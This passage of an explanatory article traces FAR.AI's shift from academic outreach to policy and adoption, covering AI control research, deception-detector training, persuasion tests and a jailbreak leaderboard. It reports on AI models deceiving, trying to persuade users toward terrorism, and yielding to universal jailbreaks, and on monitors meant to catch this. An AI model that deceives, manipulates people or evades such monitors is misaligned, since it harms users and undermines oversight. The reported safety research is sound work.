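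ARC's history is a good argument against this. A team there tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023, when very few academics worked on such tests. A handful of people with little academic following had passed their work directly to the leading AI company. The team later became METR, a separate nonprofit, and Gleave evidently values what they built, since he sits on its board. He could fairly answer that one small team can't test every model or find all the flaws in its own methods, and a larger field helps with both.

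Work on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers, has appeared both on the forums and at academic conferences. Gleave credits Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, with pioneering it. Redwood's researchers post frequently on the forums and published their main early paper at ICML in 2024. FAR.AI then helped run conferences on the subject, and about 200 people came to the one in April 2026. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, leading AI companies are now putting control into practice. This may be the best argument for letting organizations specialize, because Redwood had the idea and FAR.AI brought more people to it.

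### Scientists who advise governments

FAR.AI began to address governments through scientists. In October 2023 it worked with Russell's research center at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation to organize the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio and Russell convened it with two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Like the Alignment Workshops, the dialogue brought prominent researchers together to discuss AI risk, but it was meant to produce a joint statement that officials could use.

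Two more dialogues followed in 2024. In Beijing that March, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for agreements on how countries would prepare for an emergency. The professors were there because governments might listen to them, and they did not need to change what they studied.

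Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the first dialogue, founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent the forum its charitable status and managed its money. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum started to become independent in the second half of 2024. In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI announced that the separation was complete. Gleave joined the forum's board.

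The Safe AI Forum has since found its own funding. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. By that standard, the forum is one of FAR.AI's clearest incubation successes, although it is a diplomatic project rather than a research agenda.

The statements may have reached officials. Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have used them as a reference for policy. Zhang helped convene the dialogues, so this is not independent evidence, but Zhang is also a former president of Baidu who works at Tsinghua University, and is better placed than most to know whether China's government has done so.

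### Officials and journalists in the room

In 2025 FAR.AI began inviting policymakers to its events. It held its first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington at the end of May with the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation. More than 150 people attended. Gleave thought regulators believed they had to either slow down useful technology or leave it alone. He thought the right inventions would give them more options.

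One bill on the conference program, from Representative Bill Foster, aimed to make it harder to smuggle advanced chips past export controls by having the chips report their location. The conference also covered New York's RAISE Act, which would require safety plans from the largest AI developers, according to *AI in 2025*. More than 200 people came to the second conference in March 2026. FAR.AI plans two more for 2027, one in Washington and its first in Brussels.

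FAR.AI held a workshop for journalists in November 2025 with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The speakers included two former White House advisers on AI, Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball, and Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Hubinger also spoke to the journalists, six years after his forum series introduced mesa-optimizers and explained the danger of hidden goals to readers of the Alignment Forum.

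FAR.AI's *Past Events* page lists 11 events for 2025 and 2026. Four are Alignment Workshops, three are for policymakers or journalists, and four cover particular technical subjects such as security, control and verification. One of the technical events was a May 2026 workshop with CAIS on how to check claims about AI systems, so the two nonprofits, which both first sought out academics, now share this newer audience too.

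Some of FAR.AI's work is now intended for officials from the start. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project to help the office judge whether such models make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI leads the work with two other nonprofits, SecureBio and SaferAI. They will describe how someone might misuse a model, propose thresholds for unacceptable risk, build tests, and attack the models' safeguards.

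The reader of this research is an official who has to decide whether a model breaks the law. That official would very much like a reliable test of an old idea, even though an ML reviewer might find it boring. The official also can't put off the decision until the next NeurIPS deadline. Some results will be too dangerous to publish in full, which would make them nearly useless to a doctoral student who needs citations.

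Gleave is also on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, and the panel advises the AI Office. CAIS (2026) announced in June that one of its researchers, Mantas Mazeika, had been appointed to the panel too. The office presumably wants both Gleave's advice and FAR.AI's tests because of FAR.AI's expertise, but this means that he advises one of FAR.AI's clients.

MIRI has also shifted its attention toward governments. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, while FAR.AI wants developers to meet technical standards. Officials in Washington may hear from both organizations, and the choice between writing for LessWrong and writing for NeurIPS now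 matters much less to either.

### From research to adoption

FAR.AI now calls itself an "AI security research and adoption" nonprofit. In 2023 it was an "incubator and accelerator" whose workshops were "primarily targeted at ML researchers", as it put it in *What's New at FAR.AI*. By adoption it means getting companies and governments to use safety methods. Its website describes four steps:

1. Its own researchers look for new solutions.
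2. Workshops and grants get other researchers working on those ideas.
3. FAR.AI builds the best results into prototypes close to the size of the leading models.
4. It gets developers and governments to use them, through testing, advice and meetings.

Alongside these, it publishes rankings of how safe different models are, to give companies a reason to improve.

FAR.AI's research on training models against a lie detector has made partial progress. NeurIPS accepted the first study in 2025, and in June 2026 FAR.AI reported tests on a range of Llama and Qwen models. Undetected deception fell as the models got bigger, provided that the detector had learned from data similar to the models' later training data. Gleave plans to release more honest versions of large public models, show developers that they lose nothing by using the method, and then ask governments to expect something at least as good.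 The plan is sensible, but its last two steps depend on developers and governments, which FAR.AI can't compel to act.

FAR.AI's work on persuasion shows that companies' adoption of its findings can be fragile. In August 2025 FAR.AI published a test of whether chatbots would try to talk people into things like joining a terrorist group. Many tried without any jailbreak. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer versions of their models made fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI celebrated this in its newsletter. Six months later it tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google's next major model, which complied with almost every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had kept improving, which suggests that a fix can last if the company repeats it for every new model.

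Companies also disagree about what needs fixing. Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that one developer treated a serious jailbreak as a top priority, while another said of a similar one, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." At a FAR.AI workshop on reading models' reasoning, someone suggested that companies tell each other before training a model that reasons in a form people can't read. The companies wouldn't have had to reveal how they did it, but people still resisted the idea because they feared it would leak trade secrets.

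FAR.AI responded by making the comparison public. In July 2026 it launched an AI Security Leaderboard, after testing four leading models against about 1,500 combinations of known tricks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of less than $300 each.

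The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, so passing it is only a minimum standard. It is somewhat like an academic benchmark, with a score that outsiders can understand, but the scores are meant to embarrass companies and inform their customers. FAR.AI could lose some goodwill as a result. Gleave had said the year before that FAR.AI was on good terms with both companies and governments because it had no power over them.

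### Where academics fit

In this plan, academics contribute mainly at the second step, where they test an idea, extend it, and find mistakes that its inventors missed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists FAR.AI's goals for 2028: three to five major technical breakthroughs, influence over the safety standards that leading companies adopt, and better-informed decision makers. None of these goals concerns the number of professors working on alignment. FAR.AI can also skip the second step, as it did when it took its GPT-5 results straight to OpenAI.

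FAR.AI's most visible recent successes in robustness have also been with companies. Gleave spent a decade doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, which is stopping a chatbot from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. An attacker has to keep the model cooperative for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. AI companies built and run many of the defenses he describes, such as separate monitors that read a model's inputs, reasoning and answers. He is much less hopeful about public models, which his team has always broken within a few hours.

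Academics still do work that the later steps depend on. Jailbreaking a model may make its answers worse, and if they get much worse, the jailbreak is less dangerous than it looks. Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich measured drops in accuracy of up to 92%. Later research at Anthropic found that the drop nearly disappears in newer models, so Gleave advises against relying on the drop for safety. Professors can build careers on studies showing that a company's safeguards failed, which the company itself has little reason to publish. FAR.AI has since given Tramèr a grant, and it has a further $2 million for outside research on making public models safer.

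Academics were FAR.AI's main audience in 2023. They are now one of the groups it needs, and it still meets them mainly through the Alignment Workshops. Gleave said in 2025 that if FAR.AI ever took on a regulator's role, it could move its events into a separate organization to protect their independence. It had already done this with the International Dialogues for other reasons.
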